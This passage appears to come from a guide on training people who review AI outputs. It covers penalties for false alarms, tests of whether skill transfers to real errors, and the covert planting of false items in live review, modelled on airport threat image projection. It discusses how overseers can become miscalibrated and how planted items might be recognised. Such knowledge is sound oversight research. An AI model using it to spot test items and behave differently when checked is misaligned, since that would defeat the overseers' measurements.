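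Training should also distinguish claiming an error from asking for more evidence. ChatGPT's request for fuller measurements of the correct sample was reasonable, but its remark about the melting point was not. Overseers should be able to answer "I can't tell without checking" as well as "true" or "false". Otherwise the trainer will count sensible caution as a wrong rejection.

Estimating an overseer's false-alarm rate requires many outputs verified as correct. If an overseer rejects 10 of 50 correct outputs, the rate is 20% with a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. The correct outputs should come from the system's real work, and experts should verify them as carefully as they verify false items.

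### Choosing true items and setting penalties

At least half of the practice items should be true, and some of these should be surprising. For example, "Sweden had a 30 February in 1712" is true, though it sounds invented. Sweden had skipped a leap day in 1700 as part of a gradual calendar change, and added an extra day when it abandoned the plan. An overseer who rejects this sentence without looking it up has learned to distrust odd claims instead of checking them.

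The trial that weeds out obvious false items by testing them on untrained people can also identify surprising true ones, for example those that at least a third of people call false. Researchers should report results for surprising and ordinary true items separately, because a combined average can hide suspicion caused by the training, just as the famous headlines did. Surprising true items should not dominate the set, or overseers may learn that the strangest claims are usually true.

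Scores and pay should penalise wrong rejections. A bonus for every error found, with no deduction for false alarms, rewards an overseer for rejecting everything. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy works. In a meta-analysis of 30 experiments, financial incentives were the only intervention that made people better at telling true from false without making them more or less inclined to call things false, although only 1,246 people received the incentives and the task was to judge news.

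The penalty for wrong rejections has to allow for false outputs being more common in practice sets than in live work. Suppose a missed error does 30 times as much harm as a wrong rejection in live work, where true outputs outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. To favour the same rejection threshold in a practice set with equal numbers of each, a wrong rejection should lose an overseer 49/30, or about 1.6, times as many points as a missed error, even though it does far less harm in any single case. This assumes that overseers carry their threshold over from practice to live work. Those who also adjust it on learning that errors are rare could become too lenient.

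Before live work starts, overseers should hear the system's actual error rate as a plain count, such as "experts found errors in 20 of the last 1,000 outputs". A general warning that the system makes mistakes is a poor substitute. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. No trial seems to have tested whether stating the error rate prevents this among overseers, and a low figure could make them careless about rare errors. The count should also come from a large sample, because two errors in 100 outputs would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

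### When to stop or change the training

A limit on the false-alarm rate alone would be too crude, because a small rise can be worthwhile if overseers also catch many more errors. A better rule combines the two changes at the real base rate. Before training begins, the manager decides how many wrong rejections one caught error is worth. After training, the value of the change per 1,000 outputs is

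(extra errors caught × that number) − extra wrong rejections.

Suppose catching one error matters as much as avoiding 30 wrong rejections. If training takes an overseer from 12 catches to 15 and from 196 wrong rejections to 333, the net change is 3 × 30 − 137 = −47, so the training has made the overseer's work less useful. If the overseer had reached 15 catches with no extra wrong rejections, the net change would have been +90.

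The rule needs enough data to be fair. If 20 overseers each judge 50 false and 50 true items before training and the same number of new items afterwards, their pooled value has a standard error of at least 23. A result of −47 is about two standard errors below zero, which is enough to act on. For a single overseer, tracking the false-alarm rate is more practical. With 100 true items before training and 100 after, a rise from 20% to 34% is a little more than twice its standard error.

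A negative value is a reason to pause the exercises with false items and find out what has changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that the same shift in bias can arise because people demand more evidence before accepting a claim or because every claim has come to seem less believable to them. If overseers are only demanding more evidence, a reminder of the base rate and the penalties should lower the false-alarm rate in a retest with new items. If the rate stays high, they need practice mostly on correct outputs from the real system, with an explanation each time they reject one. If a group's value is still negative after that, the group should return to its earlier way of working, and the trainer should rebuild the item set before anyone else uses it.

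## Testing whether the skill carries over to real errors

An overseer who catches more false practice items without rejecting more true ones may have learned only how to handle that practice set. The training is meant to help with errors that an AI system makes in ordinary work, often on other subjects and after the system has been updated. Completing a course does not guarantee that an overseer can catch those errors. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training, for example, still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

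### Four kinds of transfer

Suppose overseers have practised on passages about the calendar, each with one figure changed by a language model. A later test can differ from this practice in four ways.

| What is new in the test | Example | What the overseer must have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Only the items | A wrong number of days in another calendar passage | How to find such an error, and not just the answers to the practice items |
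| The topic | A wrong dose in a passage about medicine | A check that works without knowing about calendars, and when to use it |
| The error type or the AI model | A missing exception, or a passage by a newer model | A habit of checking that does not depend on familiar signs |
| The origin of the error | A mistake the system made while answering a user | How to look for errors that nobody designed, in answers that may contain several or none |

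A team has to measure these separately, because success at one says little about the others.

### New items of the same kind

The evidence is best for new items that closely resemble the practice items. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US intelligence analysts judged whether each of 40 images was a real photograph or AI-generated. They then took a 30-minute lesson on the flaws in AI-generated images and judged 40 more. Half saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the rest saw them in the opposite order. Average d′ rose by 0.36, with no clear change in bias.

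The paper also reports a 9-point gain in accuracy, which is too high. Accuracy rose from about 72% to 73% in one group and from about 68% to 78% in the other, so the average gain was 5.5 points. The 9 points are the difference between the two groups' gains, which arises because one set of images was easier than the other. Averaged across the groups, the analysts gained about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real photographs, whereas the paper concludes that they improved mainly on real photographs. Since every analyst took the lesson, practice alone may explain part of the 5.5-point gain.

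Spotting an AI-generated image is also a different task from spotting a false statement, because images often have visible flaws. The study supports only the claim that a short lesson can help professionals with new examples of what they have just studied.

### New topics

Transfer to a new topic can fail even when the task stays the same. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019), 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum school answered questions with numerical answers, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. For each question, they gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the true value. Twenty-five of them then received a report on their results, with advice such as giving wider ranges.

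On new general-knowledge questions, about 59% of the trained group's ranges contained the true value, up from 42%. On questions about petroleum engineering, the figure was only 50%, no better than for the 29 people who had received no report. The trained group had started slightly lower than the others, so the rise from 42% to 50% could be a small amount of transfer or chance.

Babadimas and colleagues suspect trainees did not recognise that the skill applied. Advice about the Nile may not come to mind when the question is about the stiffness of sandstone. They propose telling people to use what they learned, but did not test this. They also cite research on analogies in which people found a general method more easily after seeing several different problems. This is a reason to train overseers on more than one subject.

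This was a small undergraduate project, and the researchers moved two people who failed a quiz about the report into the untrained group. The task also differs from judging statements true or false. In the study of Canadian intelligence analysts, a course improved calibration on ranges but worsened it on true/false statements. Still, the result fits Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that calibration training carried over to only some tasks.

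### A dispute over wider transfer

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) reported much wider transfer. Sixty-one people recruited online decided which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). Over eight sessions and 2,160 trials, 29 of them earned points when their confidence matched their accuracy, while the other 32 earned points for succeeding with harder images. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 75% of the time.

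The first group's confidence scores improved, with a similar improvement on a memory test that was not part of the training. The second group's scores fell slightly.

People can score better without getting better at telling which of their answers are right. The scoring rule treated confidence ratings of 1 to 4 as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Someone who is right 75% of the time and rates every answer 2 scores 0.64 out of 1. Rating every answer 3 instead raises the score to 0.81. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Both this and average confidence rose, but it was unclear from the data whether either change on its own had carried over to the memory test.

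Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, argue that the experiment did not show a real improvement in self-knowledge. Rewards for accurate confidence began only after the first test, and rewards can raise confidence by themselves. The meaning of the confidence scale also changed. In the first test, people would naturally use "very low confidence" for a guess, which has a 50% chance of being right. During training, the same rating meant they were sure they were wrong, so they had a reason to raise their ratings.

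Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In their simulations, a general rise in confidence improved the score but made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, whereas in the experiment confidence became a better guide. Rouy and colleagues answer that people who mostly use the top two ratings may apply them more consistently than people who use all four, which could look like an improvement.

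Rouy and colleagues also reanalysed the original data and found that the improvement came abruptly at the start of training. From the first training session to the last, the trained group improved no more than the other group. They then repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and a consistent scale. The Bayes factor was 0.17, meaning the data were about six times more likely if training produced no improvement than if it did.

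The replication has weaknesses too. It included only 18 people, and the researchers compared them with the original study's second group instead of recruiting a new one. Participants also received instructions and practice with feedback before their first confidence ratings. If people learn most from their first feedback, as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, some learning may have happened before the first measurement.

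On balance, it is credible that the improvement in scores carried over to the memory test, but a general shift in confidence is enough to explain it. Such a shift would probably affect an overseer's confidence on any subject, and it would do harm wherever that confidence was already accurate or too high. Judging the brightness of lines is also very different from judging whether a written claim is true, so neither paper helps much in predicting how overseers will do on new topics.

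### New error types and newer models

Studies of AI-generated faces show how quickly the signs people learn to look for can stop being useful. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 faces from each of five image generators and recorded how often particular flaws occurred.

| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | GRAM-HD (2023) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
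|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | None | None |
| Hair merging with skin | 20–50% | Over 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Overly smooth skin | None | None | None | Over 50% | 1–20% |
| Abnormal skin pattern | 1–20% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | None |

Someone who had learned to identify StyleGAN3 faces by checking the teeth would find nothing wrong with the teeth in GPT-5's faces. Scientific American points out that the signs may disappear even within a single generator, after a software update or with a different prompt.

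Guo and colleagues gave some of their 524 participants a general lesson and others a lesson on one generator. Both lessons helped in most cases, and the specific ones generally helped more. However, the general lesson was based on flaws from all five generators in the study, so the experiment could not show how people would do on a new one.

Other recent studies have the same gap. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used StyleGAN3 for both their five-minute training and the test. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, tested people on two kinds of generator, but their lesson covered both. They found a small gain, but people also wrongly rejected more real faces, and they expect their guidelines to need changes for future generators. The Czech study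 of AI-written text also used only one model, GPT-4o.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by training people to judge faces by overall impression instead of particular flaws. All 45 participants improved, and average accuracy on new faces nearly doubled. The researchers think such impressions may stay useful for longer because they reflect how generators work, but they have yet to test this. In the University of Victoria news release *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says the next step is to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators.

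According to *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), simple automatic detectors are almost perfect on images from a generator they have seen but often miss those from a different family. The standard test therefore uses images from generators left out of training. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, attribute such failures to too little variety in the training images and say that more data alone is not enough. People may generalise better than software, but a trainer can still guard against this problem by using false items from several models.

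There is even less evidence on whether the skill carries over to new types of error. No study covered here trained people on some types of factual error and tested them on others. The nearest example is CriticGPT, an AI system that learned to ignore error types that were rare in its training.

### Why real errors may be different

Most false items come from asking a model to write something wrong. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, argue that these errors differ from natural ones because nobody ordinarily uses a model that way. In their view, collecting a model's own mistakes on prepared questions is better, but such questions are simpler and more uniform than what users ask.

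AuthenHallu is a set of 400 real conversations, each with two requests and two replies. People checked all 800 replies by hand and found errors in 251, or 31%. The rate was 60% for maths and number problems.

| Kind of error | Replies |
|---|---|
| Conflicts with known facts | 157 |
| Does not fit the user's request | 85 |
| Contradicts itself or the earlier conversation | 9 |

The middle row matters most for overseer training. About a third of the faulty replies did not fit the request, such as one that described a drug when the user had asked how to make it. Every statement in such a reply can be true. Changing one fact in a correct text will never produce this kind of error, and overseers who see only the reply cannot catch it. Some practice items should therefore include the original request and a reply that is accurate but answers a different question.

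Ren and colleagues did not measure whether natural errors are easier or harder for people to spot. In McAleese and colleagues' code reviews, inserted bugs were harder to catch than natural ones, but the natural bugs were ones that somebody had already noticed.

Labels are also less certain for natural errors. Three annotators checked the first 200 conversations and agreed only moderately on which replies contained errors (a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only one person checked the other 200. A second expert is therefore even more important here than for written false items.

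Natural errors go out of date as well. The AuthenHallu conversations date from April to August 2023, and in one of them the model fails a simple algebra problem about the price of a bat and a ball. Current models can solve far harder problems, so practicing on such mistakes would prepare overseers for errors they will rarely meet, and could lead them to expect AI errors to be clumsy.

A trainer should record which model produced each item and when. To check whether the current system still makes an old natural error, the trainer can give it the original request 30 times. If the error never appears, its true rate on that request is probably below 10%, and the trainer can replace the item with a newer one.

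### Questions without agreed answers

Some AI outputs concern questions that nobody can settle, including many in philosophy. A critic of Davidson's proposal asked whether it could work for these questions. Trainers cannot label practice items about them, and people disagree about which philosophical arguments are good and which are manipulative. If some ways of misleading people work only in philosophy, training on other subjects would not reveal them.

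A defender replied that people may have learned almost everything they know about reasoning on questions without clear answers from questions that have them. A habit that protects people from bad arguments in science or history may also protect them in philosophy. The alternative is to have AI systems imitate human reasoning, which would make the reasoning faster but not necessarily better. The critic agreed that carrying habits over could help but thought philosophical reasoning may be partly a different kind of thinking, in which case those habits would not cover all of it.

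The studies of transfer do not settle whether the skill carries over to real errors. They give little reason to expect habits to carry over on their own, but none of them taught people how to evaluate arguments and then tested them on a distant subject. A direct test is impossible without known correct answers to score people's judgments against.

A trainer can still test parts of the skill. In an essay on free will, experts can check whether a quotation is genuine, whether the essay describes an opponent's view correctly and whether a particular step follows, even though nobody can label the conclusion true or false. A trainer can also use arguments about questions that were open when the arguments were written and have since been answered, provided that the overseers do not know the answers. Good results on both tests would make the defender's view more plausible, but would not show that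 overseers can recognise a wrong conclusion in philosophy.

### A design for the test

No study has tested overseers in all the following ways, but most of the steps are standard practice in other fields.

1. **Assign overseers to two groups at random.** One group trains. The other judges the same practice items for the same length of time without feedback, and can take the training after the last test.
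2. **Hold back some topics.** For example, half of the trained group practises on biology and law and the other half on history and programming. Each half then takes a test on the other's subjects, so the result does not depend on one choice of topic.
3. **Hold back some error types**, such as omissions and replies that do not fit the request.
4. **Hold back one AI model**, preferably the newest one that overseers will meet in their work. Its false items should contain the error types from the training, so that only the model is new.
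5. **Collect real errors from the system's logs.** Experts should check a random sample of outputs, not just errors that users have reported. If 2% of outputs are wrong, experts have to check about 1,000 to find 20 errors. The correct outputs in the test should come from the same sample.
6. **Test both groups on every kind of item**, with equal numbers of true and false items each time. Include a set of new items that resemble the practice ones, because a failure elsewhere means little if the training did not work even on those.
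7. **Test both groups again after four to six weeks**, using new items. The evidence on how long training lasts is mixed. People who had practised on headlines showed no benefit after 31 days, while Guo and colleagues found no significant decline in the detection of fake faces after five months.

The manager should decide before the test that the result on real errors counts most. Otherwise, the manager may be tempted to report the best of the six results. The first five sets each have 20 true and 20 false items, for a total of 200. At two minutes per item, they take almost seven hours, so overseers should do them over several days.

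### When the gain disappears on real errors

In this invented example, each group has 40 overseers. The table gives hit rates and false-alarm rates, with d′ in brackets.

| Test items | Untrained | Trained | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items like those in practice | 60%, 20% (1.1) | 78%, 20% (1.6) | 0.5 |
| Held-back topics | 58%, 20% (1.0) | 70%, 21% (1.3) | 0.3 |
| Held-back error types | 55%, 20% (1.0) | 64%, 21% (1.2) | 0.2 |
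| Held-back AI model | 54%, 20% (0.9) | 63%, 21% (1.1) | 0.2 |
| Real errors from the logs | 50%, 18% (0.9) | 58%, 24% (0.9) | 0.0 |
| New items like those in practice, six weeks later | 61%, 20% (1.1) | 72%, 20% (1.4) | 0.3 |

If the overseers' real d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.4, each gain has a standard error of about 0.13. The training therefore clearly worked on items like the ones overseers practiced on, and part of that gain lasted six weeks. The gains of 0.2 are too small to distinguish from chance.

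The 95% confidence interval for the gain on real errors runs from about −0.25 to 0.25. A small benefit is possible, but one as large as the gain on items like those used in practice is very unlikely. The manager should conclude that the training taught overseers to spot artificial errors, and should not relax any other check on the system because of it.

The trained overseers caught more of the real errors, but only because they had become more suspicious, and they also rejected more correct outputs.

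To find out why the gain disappeared, experts should first recheck the labels on the real errors, although wrong labels would rarely hide a gain of 0.5 completely. The trainer can then sort the real errors by type. If many are replies that do not fit the request, the training set lacked an important kind of error.

The overseers may also not have realised that their training applied, as Babadimas and colleagues suspect of the petroleum students. To test this, the trainer can give the trained overseers a new set of real outputs and remind a randomly chosen half of them to use the checks they practised. With 20 people in each half, the test can detect only a large effect. If the reminder helps, the trainer should display it on the screen during ordinary work. If it makes no difference, the trainer should rebuild the practice set around real errors and keep a fresh sample of them for the next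 test.

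## Planting false items in live work

Overseers who do well on a test of real errors can still get worse once they return to ordinary work. Someone who reviews 50 outputs a day, 2% of them false, sees about one error a day, and nobody points out the errors they miss. Planting unmarked false items in real work makes errors more frequent and shows which ones overseers miss. Airports have used this method for more than 20 years, and many employers send their staff fake phishing emails. No study covered here has tested the method over a sustained period with people who review AI outputs.

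### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. The miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a threat from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

The rarity of targets mostly affects people's response bias, not their skill at detecting them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts in reluctance, so publication bias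 may have inflated the average, but there is little doubt about the direction.

A shift like this can cancel the visible gain from training. Suppose an overseer finishes training with a 75% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, and rare errors then raise the bias measure c by 0.5. The hit rate drops to about 57% and the false-alarm rate to about 9%, although the overseer is as skilled as before. Whether this change is bad depends on how much harm false alarms do, since some reluctance to flag items is sensible when errors are rare.

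Telling people after every judgment whether they were right seems to make the effect worse. In the same meta-analysis, the shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave such feedback. Caruso and colleagues think this is because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Full feedback is impossible in live work anyway. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, points out that the human check would be unnecessary if somebody already knew the right answer.

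Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect and lead to more false alarms. The same paper describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted coloured dots. As blue dots became rare, people started calling purple ones blue. Overseers have to search long texts for errors and also judge whether doubtful claims are errors. Rare errors could therefore make them miss more or object to harmless wording, and a team has to measure both.

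### Bursts of practice and scattered items

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was placing short bursts with frequent targets and feedback between long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

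Wolfe and colleagues later tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did, so their recent training had not protected them from this effect. After a burst of frequent threats with feedback, they did better on the next series of rare ones and were more willing to report a threat.

Stopping work for a burst of extra targets is awkward, so Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered them through the task instead. Students searched for a letter T among Ls and got feedback on the planted displays but not on the real ones. Scattering the targets worked as well as showing them in a burst.

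In later experiments, the researchers used two targets, T and O, and varied how often they planted each. Detection of a target they never planted did not improve. When one target made up 80% of the planted items, detection of that target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often. Similarly, planting only wrong figures could teach overseers to check figures and nothing else.

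Planting items improved detection of the frequently planted target even without feedback, presumably because people came to expect it. Detection of the rarely planted target improved only when people got feedback, perhaps because they otherwise never learned that they had missed some.

There are two reasons not to expect gains of this size in AI review. Planted items made up 17 to 25% of the items the students saw, far more than most workplaces could tolerate. The students also made too few false alarms for the researchers to calculate d′. In one experiment, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. A slightly lower threshold for reporting a target could have produced that gain while raising a false-alarm rate of 1% only to about 1.8%, which would be easy to overlook. However, the eye movements suggest that searching did improve, because people less often missed a target by never looking at it.

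A second reviewer may help as much as planted items do. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (planted items) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A team that can have two overseers check everything may therefore want planted items mainly to measure detection.

### How airports do it

Threat image projection is the longest-running scheme of this kind. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. A screener who doesn't react in time gets a message about the missed image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005,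 *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

The system records every hit and miss. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate is below a set minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck.

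| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Projected images per screener (average, with range over eight half-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 (93 to 189) |
| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about individuals | 214 (159 to 324) |
| 0.9 | The ideal for decisions about individuals | 481 (357 to 728) |

The required number grew over the years because hit rates approached 90% and screeners' scores became too similar to rank. Screeners may have become more skilled or started to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two collections had about 1,000 images, showing some 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year.

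Screeners who catch more projected images also tend to catch more real threats. In 1,184 covert tests, auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners, who found 79% of them. A screener's odds of passing a covert test were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their hit rate on projected images. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so a hit rate on planted items is better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

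The evidence that projection improves detection is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole and colleagues in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found their work more engaging. The airports were not assigned the system at random, so early adopters may have been better run in other ways.

### What simulated phishing has achieved

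In a phishing simulation, an employer sends staff a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email, and anyone who falls for it sees a training page. Unlike threat image projection, this practice has been tested in large randomised trials, and the results are poor.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The training page did not make people more resistant to later emails and may have made them more susceptible. In 2025, Ho and colleagues published a trial in which about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, received ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees assigned to training failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who got none.

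In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) found that the practice works by periodically reminding employees of the threat, and that employees rarely read the training material because they have little time and doubt that it is useful. Forcing the most susceptible employees to take the training did not help, because even they mostly knew what a phishing email looks like but failed to pay attention.

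The phishing trials are therefore weaker evidence against planting false items than they first appear. Both trained and untrained employees received the simulated emails, so the trials mainly tested the training page shown after an employee failed. If the emails help by reminding employees to be alert, both groups got that benefit, and comparing them would not measure it.

The remaining contrast with airports probably has several causes. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied each saw about 13 projected threats a week, whereas employees in the hospital trial got about one simulated email a month. Looking for threats is a screener's whole task, while employees reading email are trying to do something else. Screeners also learn about both their successes and their failures within seconds. Part of the contrast may also not be real, because nobody has put threat image projection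 through a comparable trial.

Overseers are closer to screeners on most of these points, since finding errors is their job and a manager can choose how often to plant them. Unlike screeners, though, overseers may need several minutes and outside sources to check a claim. A reminder can prompt them to start a check, but they still need the knowledge to finish it.

### A procedure for AI review

No study has tested these steps together on overseers. Most of them copy airport practice.

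1. Tell overseers that the scheme exists, roughly how many items to expect and what will happen to the results. Do not reveal which items are planted or when they will come. Screeners know about threat image projection too, and it still separates good performance from bad.
2. Prepare each item in advance. Take an old output from the system's logs, insert one error and have experts confirm it, as for any false item. Airports that use whole prepared images can likewise inspect them first and discard unrealistic ones. Since the request is an old one, no user is waiting for the answer.
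3. Plant one or two false items per 50 outputs, at random times. Give different overseers different items on any one day. The phishing study *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) divided staff into 30 random groups partly to stop colleagues from warning each other, and never sent anyone the same email template twice.
4. Plant an equal number of outputs that experts have verified as correct, to measure false alarms as well. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false-alarm rates because the airport's system recorded only hits and misses for individual screeners.
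5. Disclose the result as soon as the overseer has given a verdict. Show a message after a caught error, a missed error or the rejection of a correct output, with the explanation and the correct statement. Leave out the message after a correct acceptance, because a long run of them could strengthen the expectation that nothing is wrong.
6. Withdraw the item whatever the verdict was, and keep the verdict out of any data that will train a model.
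7. Send every error that an overseer reports in a real output to a second person. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may take a bag to be safe once the system shows that no fictional threat was present. The reverse is true: if nobody planted the suspected error, it may be a real one.
8. Vary the stock. It should cover all the kinds of error that overseers meet, including replies that are accurate but do not fit the request, and its mix should change when the AI system does.

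An overseer who reviews 50 outputs a day, one of which contains a real error, would see two errors a day if one more were planted. With the planted correct output included, errors would make up about 4% of the work, which is similar to the rate at airports but far below the rate in Becker and colleagues' experiments. To match the lowest share of planted items in those experiments, the overseer would have to judge about ten planted errors a day. At two minutes each, the overseer would spend 20 minutes on outputs nobody needs. A short burst of practice at the start of a shift might be a better use of that time. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that the effects of frequent targets and feedback persist into later work, but nobody has measured how long they would last in AI review.

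Showing an overseer one new false item per working day takes about 240 items a year. If only 15% of first drafts pass the filters for obvious errors, that requires 1,600 drafts.

### How many planted items a measurement takes

The number of planted items needed to estimate a hit rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m².

Estimating a hit rate near 50% with a margin of 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96, planted errors. The table shows how long that takes at one planted error per overseer per day.

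| Margin | Planted errors | One overseer | Twenty overseers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 43 | 43 working days | 3 working days |
| ±10 points | 96 | 96 working days | 5 working days |
| ±5 points | 384 | 384 working days | 20 working days |

Ninety-six working days is about four and a half months, and the overseer's skill and the AI system may both change in that time. The manager therefore has to pool results across overseers, which gives a weekly figure for the team but not for any one person.

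Pooling works only if the items vary. If all 20 overseers get the same five items, the week's result depends largely on whether those five were easy. The 96 verdicts should come from as many different items as possible.

Detecting a change in the hit rate takes far more data than measuring the rate at one time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, a team needs about 390 planted errors before the change and 390 after it. With twenty overseers, collecting each set would take about a month.

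The number of planted items needed to rank overseers depends on how much their true hit rates differ. If those rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 items per overseer would give a reliability of 0.8. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the same reliability would take 400. At one item per working day, even 100 items would take about five months, so planted items are a poor basis for quick decisions about a single person.

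### What can go wrong

The worst outcome is that a planted error reaches a user. If twenty overseers each see one planted error a day for 240 days a year, they see 4,800 and, at a hit rate of 50%, approve 2,400. If the software failed to withdraw one in every 1,000 of those, two or three false answers that the organisation wrote to be convincing would reach users each year. Removal must therefore never depend on the overseer catching the error. Each planted item should carry a hidden identifier that a separate program checks before anything leaves the review system, and somebody should confirm at the end of each day that the number withdrawn equals the number planted. Overseers may also copy text into notes or messages before they give a verdict, so the disclosure should ask them to delete any copies. Urgent work should contain no planted items.

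Resentment is harder to measure. The screeners reported that the work was more engaging, which is encouraging, but some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their results, which is unfair when samples are small. Suppose 20 equally skilled overseers, all with a real hit rate of 50%, each judge 20 planted errors. There is about a 70% chance that at least one of them will catch six or fewer and look incompetent just through bad luck. A manager should respond to low scores first with more practice, and should not use them to decide pay or dismissal until they are based on a few hundred items and agree with other evidence.

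Overseers may also learn to recognise planted items instead of finding errors, as baggage screeners have reported doing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

The effect on detection was smaller than this suggests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. A threat lying at an odd angle to its surroundings was easier to find, but without such flaws the airport's overall miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Nearly empty bags and trays distorted the results much more. Leaving out those images lowered the detection rate by about ten points. A team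 that plants errors mostly in short, simple outputs would likewise overestimate how well its overseers catch errors.

Planted items may be easier to recognize in text than in X-rays, for example because of an outdated reference, a change of style or a request that looks unlike the day's other work. A manager can test for this by showing overseers 50 planted errors and 50 real ones, with each error already marked, and asking which were planted. If they classify about 60 or more of the 100 correctly, guessing is an unlikely explanation and the planted items need to be more realistic. The manager should also have experts recheck a random sample of approved and rejected outputs from live work. If overseers catch 80% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones in that sample, their score on planted items overstates how well they catch real errors.
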